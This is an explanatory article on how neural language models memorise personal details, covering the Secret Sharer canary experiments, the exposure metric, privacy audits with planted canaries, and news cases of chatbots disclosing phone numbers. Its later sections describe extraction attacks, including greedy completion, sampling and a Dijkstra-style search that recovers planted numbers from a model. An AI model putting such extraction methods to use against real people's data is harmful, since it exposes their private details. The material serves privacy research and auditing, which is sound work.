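# Memorisation of personal details by neural language models: the Secret Sharer experiments and differential privacy

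## What it means for a model to memorise a personal detail

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, which nearly always contains facts about identifiable people, such as names, addresses, illnesses, or a card number that someone pasted into an email. When part of this material can be recovered from the trained model, researchers say that the model has memorised it. They worry most about details that occur only once or a few times in the training text, because a developer might expect a single sentence among millions to be unrecoverable, when often it can be recovered.

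Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed this with a very small experiment in *The Secret Sharer*. They took a 5 MB version of the Penn Treebank, made up of financial news text, and added one sentence: "My social security number is 078-05-1120". They then trained a two-layer LSTM on it, an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The network had about 600,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They stopped training when the network predicted unseen text best, so training for too long could not explain the result. When they entered the sentence as far as "078-" and repeatedly took the most likely next character, the model produced the rest of the number. In repeated runs, the first two to four digits were enough for the model to complete the other seven to five. A blind guess at those remaining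 digits would be right between once in ten million tries and once in a hundred thousand.

The number is safe to print because the Social Security Administration has voided it. The agency's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth* recounts that a wallet manufacturer put its secretary's real number on sample cards in 1938, and that more than 40,000 people eventually reported it as their own. Because of this history, the number appears in many places on the open web, so the test would not work on a model trained on that text. In a small file of financial news, the added sentence was presumably the only source.

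A network can memorise a detail from its training text without storing the whole text. Carlini and colleagues first argue that their network was too small to hold a copy, but their own later figures make this look doubtful. Its 600,000 parameters take up 2.4 MB at 32 bits each, and the text compresses to 1.7 MB. So they rounded every parameter to one of 256 values, which cut the model to about 0.6 MB, too small for even the compressed text. It predicted text almost as well as before, and a useless random number planted in its training text could still be extracted.

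### Next-token prediction, log-perplexity and bits

A language model works on tokens, which may be characters, words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a sequence gives the probability of the whole:

Pr(x₁…xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters so that real text gets a higher probability. The training program draws a batch of passages and computes a loss for each one, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. It then works out the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

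θ_new = θ_old − η × (average gradient of the loss over the batch)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Each passage contributes its own gradient to the average, so the sentence with the social security number affects the parameters just as a sentence about bond prices does. The formula has no term for whether a passage is private or whether learning it would help with any other text. In small experiments like this one, training also goes through the same data many times, and the sentence affects the parameters each time. Non-private training is ordinary training like this, with no formal limit on how much one record can influence the model. Differentially private training sets such a limit.

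To see how far a particular sentence has got into the model, Carlini and colleagues use its log-perplexity:

log-perplexity(x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁…xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Log-perplexity is measured in bits. A choice among N equally likely possibilities amounts to log₂ N bits, which is one bit for a coin toss, about 3.3 for a decimal digit, and about 29.9 for nine digits, which have a billion combinations. If a model gives each digit of a nine-digit number a probability of one in ten, the number's log-perplexity is the full 29.9 bits. If the model gives every correct digit a probability of 0.9, the log-perplexity is only about 0.15 bits per digit, or less than 1.4 in total. A lower log-perplexity means that the model assigns the sequence a higher probability, and training pushes log-perplexity down for every sentence in the training text.

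A low log-perplexity does not prove memorisation, however. Any decent model of English will assign a lower log-perplexity to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", because the first phrase is more like ordinary English. Carlini and colleagues point out that this can hold even if only the second phrase was in the training text. Their measure, exposure, therefore compares a secret with the other values that could have stood in its place.

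### Unintended memorisation and the attacker it assumes

A model has to retain something from its training data to learn at all, so Carlini and colleagues restrict the term "unintended memorisation" to the retention of data that is irrelevant to the task and does not help the model predict new text. A stranger's social security number is an example. It does not improve predictions about any other document, so a model could generalise ideally without retaining it.

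The 2018 definition was designed for random secrets and fits other personal details less well. A well-known author's birthplace appears in many documents, and learning it helps a model predict them. Under the definition, this is ordinary learning, even though the fact concerns an identifiable person. For a private individual who appears on two web pages, it is hard to say where useful knowledge ends and memorisation begins.

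Later researchers have mostly defined memorisation by what a test can show. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys these definitions. A string is "discoverably" memorised if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in training. It is "extractable" if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. Approximate memorisation also counts near-copies, up to a chosen number of edits. Counterfactual memorisation measures how much training on an example changes a model's output, by comparing the model with one trained without that example.

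The social security demonstration clearly passes the first of these tests. It nearly passes the second, although the person typing had to know how the sentence began and the first few digits. No one needs to train a second model to settle the counterfactual question, because a network trained without that sentence would have guessed the digits no better than chance.

How much a model leaks also depends on what access its users have. Carlini and colleagues assume curious or malicious users who can send the model a great many queries and choose each one based on earlier answers. These users cannot inspect the parameters, but they can see the probabilities the model assigns. The probabilities matter because they let an attacker score a candidate number that the model would never generate on its own, and rank thousands of candidates.

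An ordinary chatbot user has less access to the model. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, found that commercial chat interfaces report probabilities only for text the model generates, if they report them at all, so they had to recast their tests as fragments for the model to complete. The 2018 assumptions are deliberately cautious and suit a developer checking a model before release. A model that withstands the attacker they describe should also withstand a casual user, but withstanding a casual user does not show that it would withstand that attacker.

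### Four routes to a true statement about a person

Suppose a chatbot states a correct fact about someone. There are at least four ways it could have got there.

A model may have memorised a personal detail as a string of characters. For example, it may reproduce a social security number from its training text when the prompt resembles the text that preceded the number. The model can do this without connecting the number to a person.

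A model that memorises a personal detail may have stored a link between a name and a fact, in a form that survives rewording. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) represents such a link as a triple of person, property and value, such as (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). Staufer tests for a link by putting the true value and 100 false ones in turn into the same sentence and checking whether the model gives the true one the highest probability. Staufer corrects the score for the model's predictions about "this person" in general and about similar-looking names.

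Staufer ran this on 15 models and 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. On a strict measure that rewards consistency across rephrasings, Llama 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts tested about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When a single successful phrasing was enough, the rate for the well-known group rose above 80%. Measured memorisation therefore depends heavily on how many times the tester asks. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, which most people do not have.

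The third route is attribute inference, in which the model works out a fact from other clues in a text, such as dialect, a name or the mention of a local landmark, without having stored that fact in training. Finally, many chatbots can search the web while composing an answer. The software fetches a page and adds its text to the model's input, and the model copies out the relevant details, so the personal detail can be missing from the parameters altogether. Users may not know whether a search took place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this depends on both the product's instructions to the model and the model itself.

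Differentially private training affects the first two routes, because both depend on the training data. It does not remove pages from the web or stop a model from using general knowledge to interpret clues. Whether it would have prevented a given disclosure depends on which route the disclosure took, and that usually cannot be determined from the output alone.

On 13 May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that AI chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). One person affected, a software developer in Israel, began receiving customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. Novak's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone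 Number* (2026) describes the assumption behind the concern, which is that the models had retained personal data from their training text.

Novak's own test suggests that ChatGPT used live search instead. It returned a phone number that he had used for many years, along with a former address. Both were in a PDF of a freedom-of-information request that he had sent to a US agency in 2016, and he thinks the chatbot took the number from there. When asked for another number in California, it gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak. The test does not rule out memorisation, because the PDF was on the open web and could also have been in the training data.

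Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak his number, but the refusals are weak evidence of what those models had stored or could find. When given a number that Novak does publish, Gemini correctly named him as its owner.

A case from Spain is even less clear. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, reported that a man called Fernando received at least eight calls and messages meant for cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies between August and October, after Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) sets out the competing explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may once have appeared on business pages that ended up in the training data. Fernando has had the line only since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him.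 José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number without any source. Google also pointed to a possible hallucination, meaning fluent output with no basis in fact. A conventional web search for the number found nothing.

The repetition does not prove that the model stored the number. It does rule out uniform guessing, since a model that picked digits uniformly at random would practically never give the same nine-digit number for several unrelated businesses. But models do not pick digits that way, as Hernández-Orallo notes, and some combinations recur. Similarly, when Staufer and colleagues asked models about people who do not exist, several returned stock answers with high confidence, such as "+1" for a phone number. The repeated number could therefore be either stored or the product of a favoured pattern of digits.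 To tell which, someone would have to search the training data, or at least compare the number's log-perplexity with that of many alternatives across models trained on different text, and Fernando can do neither.

### Identifiers and guessable attributes

Some details are much easier to trace to training text than others. An identifier, such as a card number, is a detail that has very many possible values and points to one person. Sixteen digits allow 10¹⁶ combinations, or about 53 bits, so the baseline guess rate (the chance of guessing correctly without access to a model trained on the secret) is effectively zero. If a model with no web access produces a particular person's full card number, the number was almost certainly in its training text.

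Age is a guessable attribute, a detail with few likely values. There are 73 whole-number ages from 18 to 90, so if all are equally likely, an age carries about 6 bits of information and a guess has a 1 in 73 chance of being right. Anyone who knows that the person is a university student will guess far more accurately. A full date of birth is much harder to guess, with a chance of success that Staufer and colleagues put at less than one in 35,000. They take correct dates for public figures as a sign that the records were in the training data.

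They draw no such conclusion for guessable attributes because, in their view, one cannot tell from the output alone whether a correct answer came from a memorised record, clues in the prompt, several indirect identifiers combined, or what is common in the population.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested GPT-4o with 303 residents of the European Union and found that it produced 11 of 50 personal features, including gender and hair colour, with at least 60% accuracy. They note that accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which counts against pure majority guessing. But the probe included the first two letters of the true answer among 20 random pairs, and "bl" is a strong hint to someone's eye colour. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background also reported much higher accuracy than the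 rest, 50.3% against 28.4%.

None of this rules out that GPT-4o had stored records of these people. To find out, a researcher would need to measure how often a model that never had the records guesses the same details correctly, and to do so for many people, because one correct age is almost no evidence.

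## Measuring memorisation with planted secrets

To find out whether a model has memorised a detail, a tester has to know how the model would have treated that detail without training on it. Carlini and colleagues make this possible by planting a secret, which they call a canary. They draw a value at random, write it into a fixed sentence and add the sentence to the training text. Any other value of the same format could have been drawn instead, so those values show how the model treats numbers that were never in its training text.

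The worked example in "The Secret Sharer" uses the same kind of small network and the same financial news as the social security experiment. The canary's format is "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and the digits drawn were 281265017. After training, the model gave this canary a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits.

### Why the alternatives must share the canary's format

A score of 14.63 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000. Whether that is high depends on the model, the training text and the task, so a tester can conclude very little from the score alone. Comparing it with the score of an unrelated sentence doesn't help, as the nursery-rhyme example showed. A tester can instead compare two sentences that differ only in their digits. The opening words contribute equally to both scores, so any difference must come from the digits.

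The alternatives must also be values that nobody planted, and a fair set is hard to find when the secret is a piece of real text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, criticise tests that compare suspected training text with text written after the model's training data was collected. The later text mentions different dates and events, which may explain a difference in results between the two groups even without memorisation.

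Choosing canaries at random limits the chance of a false alarm, where a model ranks a canary highly without having trained on it. Suppose the tester draws the value uniformly from N possibilities, independently of everything else in training, and the model never trains on it. However the model ranks the strings, only k of them can occupy the first k places, so the drawn value lands there with probability at most k/N. With a billion candidates, the chance that it ranks first is one in a billion. A tester who picked 123456789 by hand would have no such guarantee, since a model could rank that string highly for other reasons.

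### Rank and exposure

The set of all values the secret could have taken is the candidate space, R. For nine digits it has 10⁹ members. The tester computes the log-perplexity of each one in the same sentence and sorts them. The canary's rank is the number of candidates whose log-perplexity is no higher than its own, with the canary itself included in the count:

rank(canary) = number of candidates r in R with log-perplexity(r) ≤ log-perplexity(canary)

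These are some of the candidates that came out near the top:

| Digits | Log-perplexity (bits) | Relation to the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 281265017 | 14.63 | the canary itself |
| 281265117 | 18.56 | one digit changed |
| 281265011 | 19.01 | one digit changed |
| 286265117 | 20.65 | two digits changed |
| 528126501 | 20.88 | shifted one place, with a 5 in front |

The canary ranks first out of a billion. The second-ranked sequence is 3.93 bits behind, which makes it about 15 times less likely. Every sequence in the table other than the canary is an altered copy of it.

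Although the model ranked the number first, a user who typed "The random number is" and always took the top suggestion would get the first digit wrong, because the model's most likely next digit was 0. Carlini (2019) reports in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* that the model completed the last five digits correctly when given the first four. A search algorithm can recover such canaries without being given any digits.

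Exposure converts rank into a measure of how much the model helps someone who is trying to guess the secret. Without the model, the best strategy is to try values in any order, which takes |R|/2 guesses on average. With the model, the guesser can work down the sorted list and will reach the canary after exactly as many guesses as its rank. The model therefore reduces the work by a factor of

(|R|/2) ÷ rank

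Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives

log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1

Carlini and colleagues drop the constant −1 to keep later formulas simple, which leaves the definition:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

The canary 281265017 has an exposure of log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, usually rounded to 30. Guessing in the order of the model's ranking finds it on the first try, compared with an expected half a billion guesses without the model. If the canary had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20 bits, and each further doubling of the rank would lower it by one bit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a better strategy than working down the list, so the real saving could be larger.

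Exposure ranges from 0 to log₂|R|, so its maximum depends on how many values the secret could take. An age, for example, cannot score much above 6. An exposure of 10 means complete memorisation for a secret with about 1,000 possible values, but for a sixteen-digit card number it means the model assigns roughly ten trillion candidates a probability at least as high as that of the true one.

### What an unplanted secret scores

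An exposure of 0 would be the wrong baseline for "no memorisation", because it means that the model ranked the secret last of all. If nobody planted the value, its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to |R|. Half the time it falls in the top half of the list. The median rank is therefore |R|/2, and the median exposure is

log₂|R| − log₂(|R|/2) = log₂ 2 = 1

By the same reasoning, an unplanted secret reaches an exposure of 2 or more a quarter of the time and 3 or more an eighth of the time. The chance of reaching e or more is about 2⁻ᵉ, which is the k/N bound of Zhang and colleagues written in bits. An exposure of 3 for a single canary is weak evidence of memorisation, while an exposure of 20 would occur by chance about once in a million trials.

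Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that the mean exposure of unplanted secrets is about 1.44, because a few of them get very high scores by chance. A developer who plants a hundred canaries and finds a mean exposure of 1.4 therefore has no evidence that the model memorised them. Jagielski prefers the median, which outliers affect less.

### Estimating exposure without scoring every candidate

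Scoring a billion candidates is feasible for a small network, but nobody can do it for card numbers or for several random words. Carlini and colleagues give two shortcuts. Both start from the fact that rank divided by |R| is simply the fraction of candidates that score at least as well as the canary, so that

exposure = −log₂ Pr[a random candidate's log-perplexity ≤ the canary's]

A tester can estimate this fraction by sampling. If 125 out of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates have a log-perplexity no higher than the canary's, the fraction is one eighth and the exposure is about 3. This works well for weakly memorised canaries but badly for strongly memorised ones, because the smallest nonzero fraction observable with 1,000 samples is 1 in 1,000, an exposure of about 10. If none of the samples has a log-perplexity that low, the tester learns only that the canary's exposure is probably about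 10 or more.

For strongly memorised canaries, Carlini and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled log-perplexities and read the fraction off the curve. They use a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side. The area under the curve to the left of the canary's log-perplexity stands in for the fraction of candidates that beat it, even when no sampled candidate lies that far out:

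exposure ≈ −log₂ (area under the fitted curve from 0 to the canary's log-perplexity)

"The Secret Sharer" compared the curve with the scores of all 10⁹ candidates and found a close match. A standard statistical test on a million of the scores found no significant difference between the two. However, that test is not very sensitive at the extremes of a distribution, and a memorised canary's score lies at the extreme left. A high estimate therefore depends on the curve having the right shape where there is almost no data.

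The fitted estimate can also exceed the true maximum. In the full list, the fraction is at least 1/|R| because the canary counts itself, but the area under a continuous curve has no such minimum. With a normal curve, a canary six standard deviations below the mean has about one billionth of the area to its left, which gives an exposure of 29.9. At seven standard deviations the exposure is 39.5, although the true maximum for a nine-digit secret is 29.9. Carlini and colleagues report estimates of 35 to 38 for several recurrent networks tested with nine-digit canaries. The excess measures how far the canary is ahead of the other candidates, not additional leaked information, and is useful for comparing two models that both rank the canary first.

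### The four-step test and Smart Compose

The test that Carlini and colleagues recommend to developers has four steps.

1. Choose a format, with a fixed part and blanks for the random part. The candidate space should suit the purpose: very unusual values approximate the worst case, and more natural ones approximate the average case.
2. Fill the blanks at random and plant the canaries. Planting some once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times shows how memorisation grows with repetition.
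3. Train the model exactly as for release, with the same architecture, optimiser, settings and number of steps, since many of these choices can change how much it memorises.
4. Compute each canary's exposure and plot it against the number of times it was in the training text.

The largest trial in the Secret Sharer experiments was on Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences as people write emails. The model was a word-level LSTM with millions of parameters, trained on the emails of millions of users, so it could have suggested a phrase memorised from one person's email to someone else. The canaries were planted sequences of five or seven random words. The first two and last two words were treated as known, and the one or three words in the middle were the secret. The team inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the model on about a billion sequences,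 using 32 graphics processors.

Canaries that occurred only once showed no sign of memorisation. Exposure rose with repetition but reached only about 10 for a canary planted 10,000 times. An exposure of 10 means that about one candidate in 1,000 scored as well as the canary or better. Carlini and colleagues describe this as the model being 1,000 times more likely to generate the canary than another random phrase, but exposure measures rank, which cannot be converted into a ratio of probabilities.

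How reassuring this is depends on the number of possible secrets. The vocabulary had tens of thousands of words. Assuming 30,000, three secret words would allow 27 trillion combinations, and an exposure of 10 would mean that the model rated about 26 billion of them at least as likely as the canary. With one secret word, the same exposure would leave only about 30 candidates, a short list for anyone who knows the surrounding words. Still, a phrase that one user writes once is much more like the canaries planted once than those planted 10,000 times.

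Carlini and colleagues conclude that a developer can use such results to limit how much the model draws from any small group of users, and can add further protections until no exposure can be measured. They also say this can ensure the model is never at risk of revealing a private phrase, but a test with random words cannot establish that for every phrase in millions of people's email.

### What the test depends on

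Carlini describes exposure as a lower bound on memorisation. A high score is strong evidence that the model has memorised the canary, but a low score may only mean that the test was weak. Several choices affect how strong the test is.

Measured exposure depends partly on how much of the surrounding text the tester knows. Carlini and colleagues tested this with nine-digit canaries, scoring the same models with different amounts of context and averaging over ten models. After ten passes through the training text, the digits alone had an exposure of 6.1. Exposure rose to 7.5 when the characters just before and after the digits were supplied. It reached 11.1 in separately trained models whose canaries had a dash between every two digits. Exposure is calculated as if the attacker knows the exact format, so an attacker who does not would get less out of the model than the figure suggests.

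The tester also needs the model's probabilities for every candidate, which a developer has but an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot usually does not. Exposure does not use the model's parameters or internal activations, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer who can inspect them might build a stronger measure.

The 2018 paper reports that the canary's exact format made little difference in practice, as long as its random part suited the purpose. Later work on larger models has found that the choice of random part can change the result by a factor of ten.

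### Stronger canaries

By 2025 two lines of research on large models seemed to contradict each other. Developers who planted random canaries reported very little memorisation, while researchers who attacked finished models kept recovering real training text. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, attribute the difference to the choice of canaries. Attackers find whatever a model has memorised best, and developers have no reason to expect random tokens to be the easiest text to memorise.

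They use a different measure from exposure, although it rests on the same comparison. The tester scores planted and unplanted canaries alike and flags every one whose loss falls below a threshold. The threshold is set so that only 1% of the unplanted canaries trip it, and the result is the share of planted canaries that do. Each canary was an ordinary passage followed by a secret of one token. Panda and colleagues chose that token in five ways: at random; from the rarest tokens in the data; so that it formed an unlikely pair with the token before it; as the token the model considered least likely; or as a brand-new token that occurred nowhere else. They then fine-tuned ten existing models, meaning that they trained them further, on a set of conversations in which each canary came up about once. Three of the models show how much the results varied:

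| Model | Random | Rarest token | Unlikely pair | Least likely to the model | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 7.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% | 28.2% |

A developer who relied on random canaries would have missed most of the leakage from the Qwen model. Panda and colleagues say that their designs consistently beat random canaries, but two of the four did worse on the Llama model. A higher learning rate raised detection of the new token in Llama to 54.6%, but made the model's predictions somewhat worse. The figures above come from training that counted only the loss on the secret token. When training counted the loss on the whole passage, as a language model's initial training does, detection of the new token in the Qwen model fell from 49.6% to 13.2%.

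Canaries can also check a claim of differential privacy. Such a claim comes with a number, epsilon, that caps how much one record can affect the result, and smaller values are stricter. If planted canaries stand out more than the cap allows, the claim is false. Jagielski shows that, for canaries planted once, the median exposure implies

epsilon ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

before allowing for sampling error. A median of 3 would thus rule out any epsilon below about 1.4. In a related audit of GPT-2 models trained with a stated epsilon of 4, Panda and colleagues' new-token canaries established that the true value was at least about 1 on average. Random canaries established only 0.09, which is hardly better than no audit.

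Audits like this one plant many canaries in a single training run to save money. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that the canaries can interfere with one another and weaken the audit. Its method picks canaries that interfere less, but a single-run audit still performs worse than one that trains several models.

Canaries that work well for testing a released model can fail when only its output is released. Some organisations fine-tune a model on private records and publish only synthetic text that it generates. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could learn from that text alone. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews and on news articles, planted about half of a set of 1,000 canaries in the training data, and measured how often a planted canary scored higher than an unplanted one, where 50% is chance. For very unusual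 canaries planted twelve times in the film reviews, the figure was 99.9% when the attacker had access to the model and 62% with only the synthetic reviews. The model memorised more unusual canaries better, but they left less trace in its output because a model prompted for a film review rarely generates nonsense.

Meeus and colleagues therefore built canaries that begin like a real record and end strangely. The natural opening makes the model more likely to produce a similar one, and the odd ending is distinctive enough to memorise. On film reviews, the attacker's success rose from 67.3% for wholly artificial canaries to 76.0% for those with a 30-word natural opening. Wholly natural canaries reached 74.1%, so the gain from mixing the two is small. On a stricter measure, the share of planted canaries detected at a 1% false alarm rate, the mixed design was not the best on either dataset. The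 kind of access made a much larger difference. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

More recent work also tries to make canaries unusual without making them nonsense. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a model write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. They planted 3,000 of these emails while fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on the Enron email collection, and held back another 3,000 for comparison. The oddest texts were the easiest to detect as training data. But when the attacker had to produce a canary's last ten tokens from its first fifty, moderately odd texts leaked most, more than canaries made from a template with an invented name, age, address, job and phone number. A developer who plants only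 realistic personal details may therefore underestimate the worst case, although such canaries probably better reflect what happens to an ordinary person's contact details.

All these designs require the developer to plant something before training. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoided this by using random strings already in the data, such as the hashes that programmers use to label files and the codes in shortened web addresses. They found tens of thousands of these strings in public training collections. Anyone who knows how such a string was generated can produce any number of alternatives that were not in the data and rank the real one among them, without retraining the model. The auditor still needs the model's probabilities and a sample of the suspected training text, and cannot choose how often each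 string occurs. A hash copied across many web pages may be far easier to memorise than a phone number that appeared once.

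## Extracting planted and real secrets from a trained model

A developer who measures exposure already knows the canary and only has to check where it ranks. An attacker doesn't know the secret and has to recover it by querying the model, which researchers call extraction. High exposure is mainly a concern if it makes extraction possible, so Carlini and colleagues built an attack to test this in "The Secret Sharer", published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2019.

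### Why the model's first choice can be wrong

The obvious attack is greedy completion, in which the attacker types the words that come before the secret and accepts the model's most likely next character each time. This worked for the social security number once the user had typed the first few digits. It fails for the canary 281265017, although the model ranks that number first. Carlini reports that the model completes the number from 2812, but it goes wrong somewhere in those first four digits when it has to predict them. This can happen because a digit's probability is the total for every number that continues with it, so a wrong digit can be the most likely even if no single number that follows from it is as likely as the canary.

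The same thing happens in much larger models. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy completion reproduced the next 36 tokens exactly. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy completion picked a different token and diverged from the passage. If it had picked the correct token, it would have reproduced the rest, because the model ranked every later token first.

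A yes-or-no test based on greedy completion would count this passage as not extractable. But most chatbots don't always pick the most likely token. When the model samples each token from its 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, it produces the full continuation 16.2% of the time. A user would therefore need about six attempts on average to see it, and would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 17. The user might not know which answer was right, but Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a phone number or card number by other means.

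Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also count near copies in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation contained a small error and had a probability of 14.8%, while the exact text had 14.3%. Adding the probability of another near copy brings the extraction risk to at least 35.8%. Near copies matter less for card numbers, since one wrong digit usually makes the number useless.

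### Searching for the likeliest string

Trying every candidate avoids the problem with greedy completion but becomes too slow for longer secrets. In an earlier version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that scoring all 10⁹ nine-digit numbers took about four hours. A sixteen-digit card number has 10¹⁶ candidates, ten million times as many, and they estimate that scoring them all would take 4,100 years on one ordinary graphics processor.

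"The Secret Sharer" reports two shortcuts that were tried first. One was to let the model generate numbers at random and keep the most likely one. This took about ten million draws to find a nine-digit canary with 90% probability, a hundred times fewer than brute force. (The 14.63 bits in the worked example would imply far fewer draws, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.) The other was beam search, which extends many partial strings one character at a time and keeps only the most likely at each length. Even with room for 10,000 partial strings, it rarely found the canary, because some opening part of the canary often ranked too low to be kept.

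The method they settled on is a shortest-path search, adapted from Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. It treats all possible partial strings as a tree. The empty string is at the root, and each digit that could come next leads along a branch to a longer string. The length of a branch is the model's surprise at that digit:

branch length = −log₂ Pr(next digit | everything before it)

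Because log-probabilities add up, the length of the path to a complete number equals the number's log-perplexity. The model therefore assigns the highest probability to the number with the shortest path.

The search keeps a priority queue, a list of partial strings ordered by the length of the path to each one. It works as follows:

1. Put the empty string in the queue with a path length of 0.
2. Remove the string with the shortest path.
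3. If that string is complete, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, get the model's probabilities for the next digit, add every one-digit extension to the queue with its new path length, and return to step 2.

The search can safely stop at the first complete string that comes off the queue because no branch has a negative length. Every string still in the queue already has a path at least as long, and adding digits cannot shorten it.

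An invented example shows the steps. Suppose the secret is a two-digit code made up of the digits 0, 2 and 5, and the model gives these probabilities:

| First digit | Probability | Followed by 0 | Followed by 2 | Followed by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Greedy completion chooses 0 and then 0 again, giving the code 00 with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The memorised code is 25, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The search finds it in four steps:

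| Step | Removed from the queue | Added to the queue (path length in bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty string (0) | 0 (1.00), 2 (1.32), 5 (3.32) |
| 2 | 0 (1.00) | 00 (2.32), 02 (2.74), 05 (2.74) |
| 3 | 2 (1.32) | 25 (1.47), 20 (5.64), 22 (5.64) |
| 4 | 25 (1.47) | none: the string is complete, so the search stops |

The search never extends the path beginning with 5, because at 3.32 bits it is already longer than the complete path to 25. That saves only one query here, but ruling out a first digit in a nine-digit tree removes a hundred million candidates.

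The more uneven the model's probabilities are, the fewer strings the search has to extend. If every digit were equally likely at every point, the search would have to extend all of the roughly 111 million partial strings of up to eight digits to finish. In practice, Carlini and colleagues found that it visited 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer strings than in that worst case.

They also sped up the search by batching. A graphics processor can evaluate thousands of strings in about the time it needs for one, so they removed many strings from the queue at once and extended them together. This cut the running time by a factor of 50 to 500, but the search was no longer guaranteed to find the most likely string, because a batch may contain a complete string alongside a partial one that would have led to a more likely result. They therefore ran the search for as many rounds again as it had taken to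 find the first complete string, then returned the most likely one found. This reduces the chance of a miss but doesn't rule it out. They could have restored the guarantee by continuing until every string left in the queue was less likely than the best complete one.

In his 2019 summary, Carlini describes the method as combining beam search with Dijkstra's algorithm and keeping a fixed set of candidates, which would also remove the guarantee. He reports that it recovered sixteen-digit card numbers and eight-character passwords with only tens of thousands of queries.

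Beam search has since proved useful for large models. Cooper and colleagues keep only about 20 partial continuations, reasoning that memorised text usually stays near the top of the list at every step. This gives a minimum figure for the chance that a model will reproduce a passage or a near copy, and takes about as much computation as generating 20 random continuations. Estimating the same chance reliably by random generation can take about 100,000 continuations. But because they start from the real text that preceded the passage and already know how it continues, they are measuring a risk rather than searching for an unknown secret.

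### The exposure at which extraction succeeds

Carlini and colleagues first tried the search on a small model trained on the financial news with one nine-digit canary planted once. The canary's exposure was above 30, and they scored all one billion candidates to confirm that it ranked first. The search found it with about 100,000 queries, 10,000 times fewer than brute force. Elsewhere they put the number at 10,000 queries for canaries with an exposure above 30. Across models of different sizes and training times, the search needed fewer queries as exposure rose.

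*The Secret Sharer* then describes several models trained with canaries planted different numbers of times, using about 2³⁰ candidates, and all brought to the same final accuracy. Extraction always succeeded when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

Since the true exposure cannot exceed 30 with that many candidates, these thresholds refer to estimates from the fitted curve. An estimate of 30 means that the curve predicts about one unplanted candidate scoring as well as the canary. At 31 it predicts half a candidate, and at 33 an eighth. The search returns the most likely string, so it can succeed only if the canary ranks first or the batching happens to miss every string ranked ahead of it. It therefore makes sense that extraction begins to work just above 30. The experiment mostly tests whether a curve fitted to a sample can identify the canaries that rank first, and it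 shows that this works for nine-digit numbers in this kind of model.

### Card and social security numbers in the Enron emails

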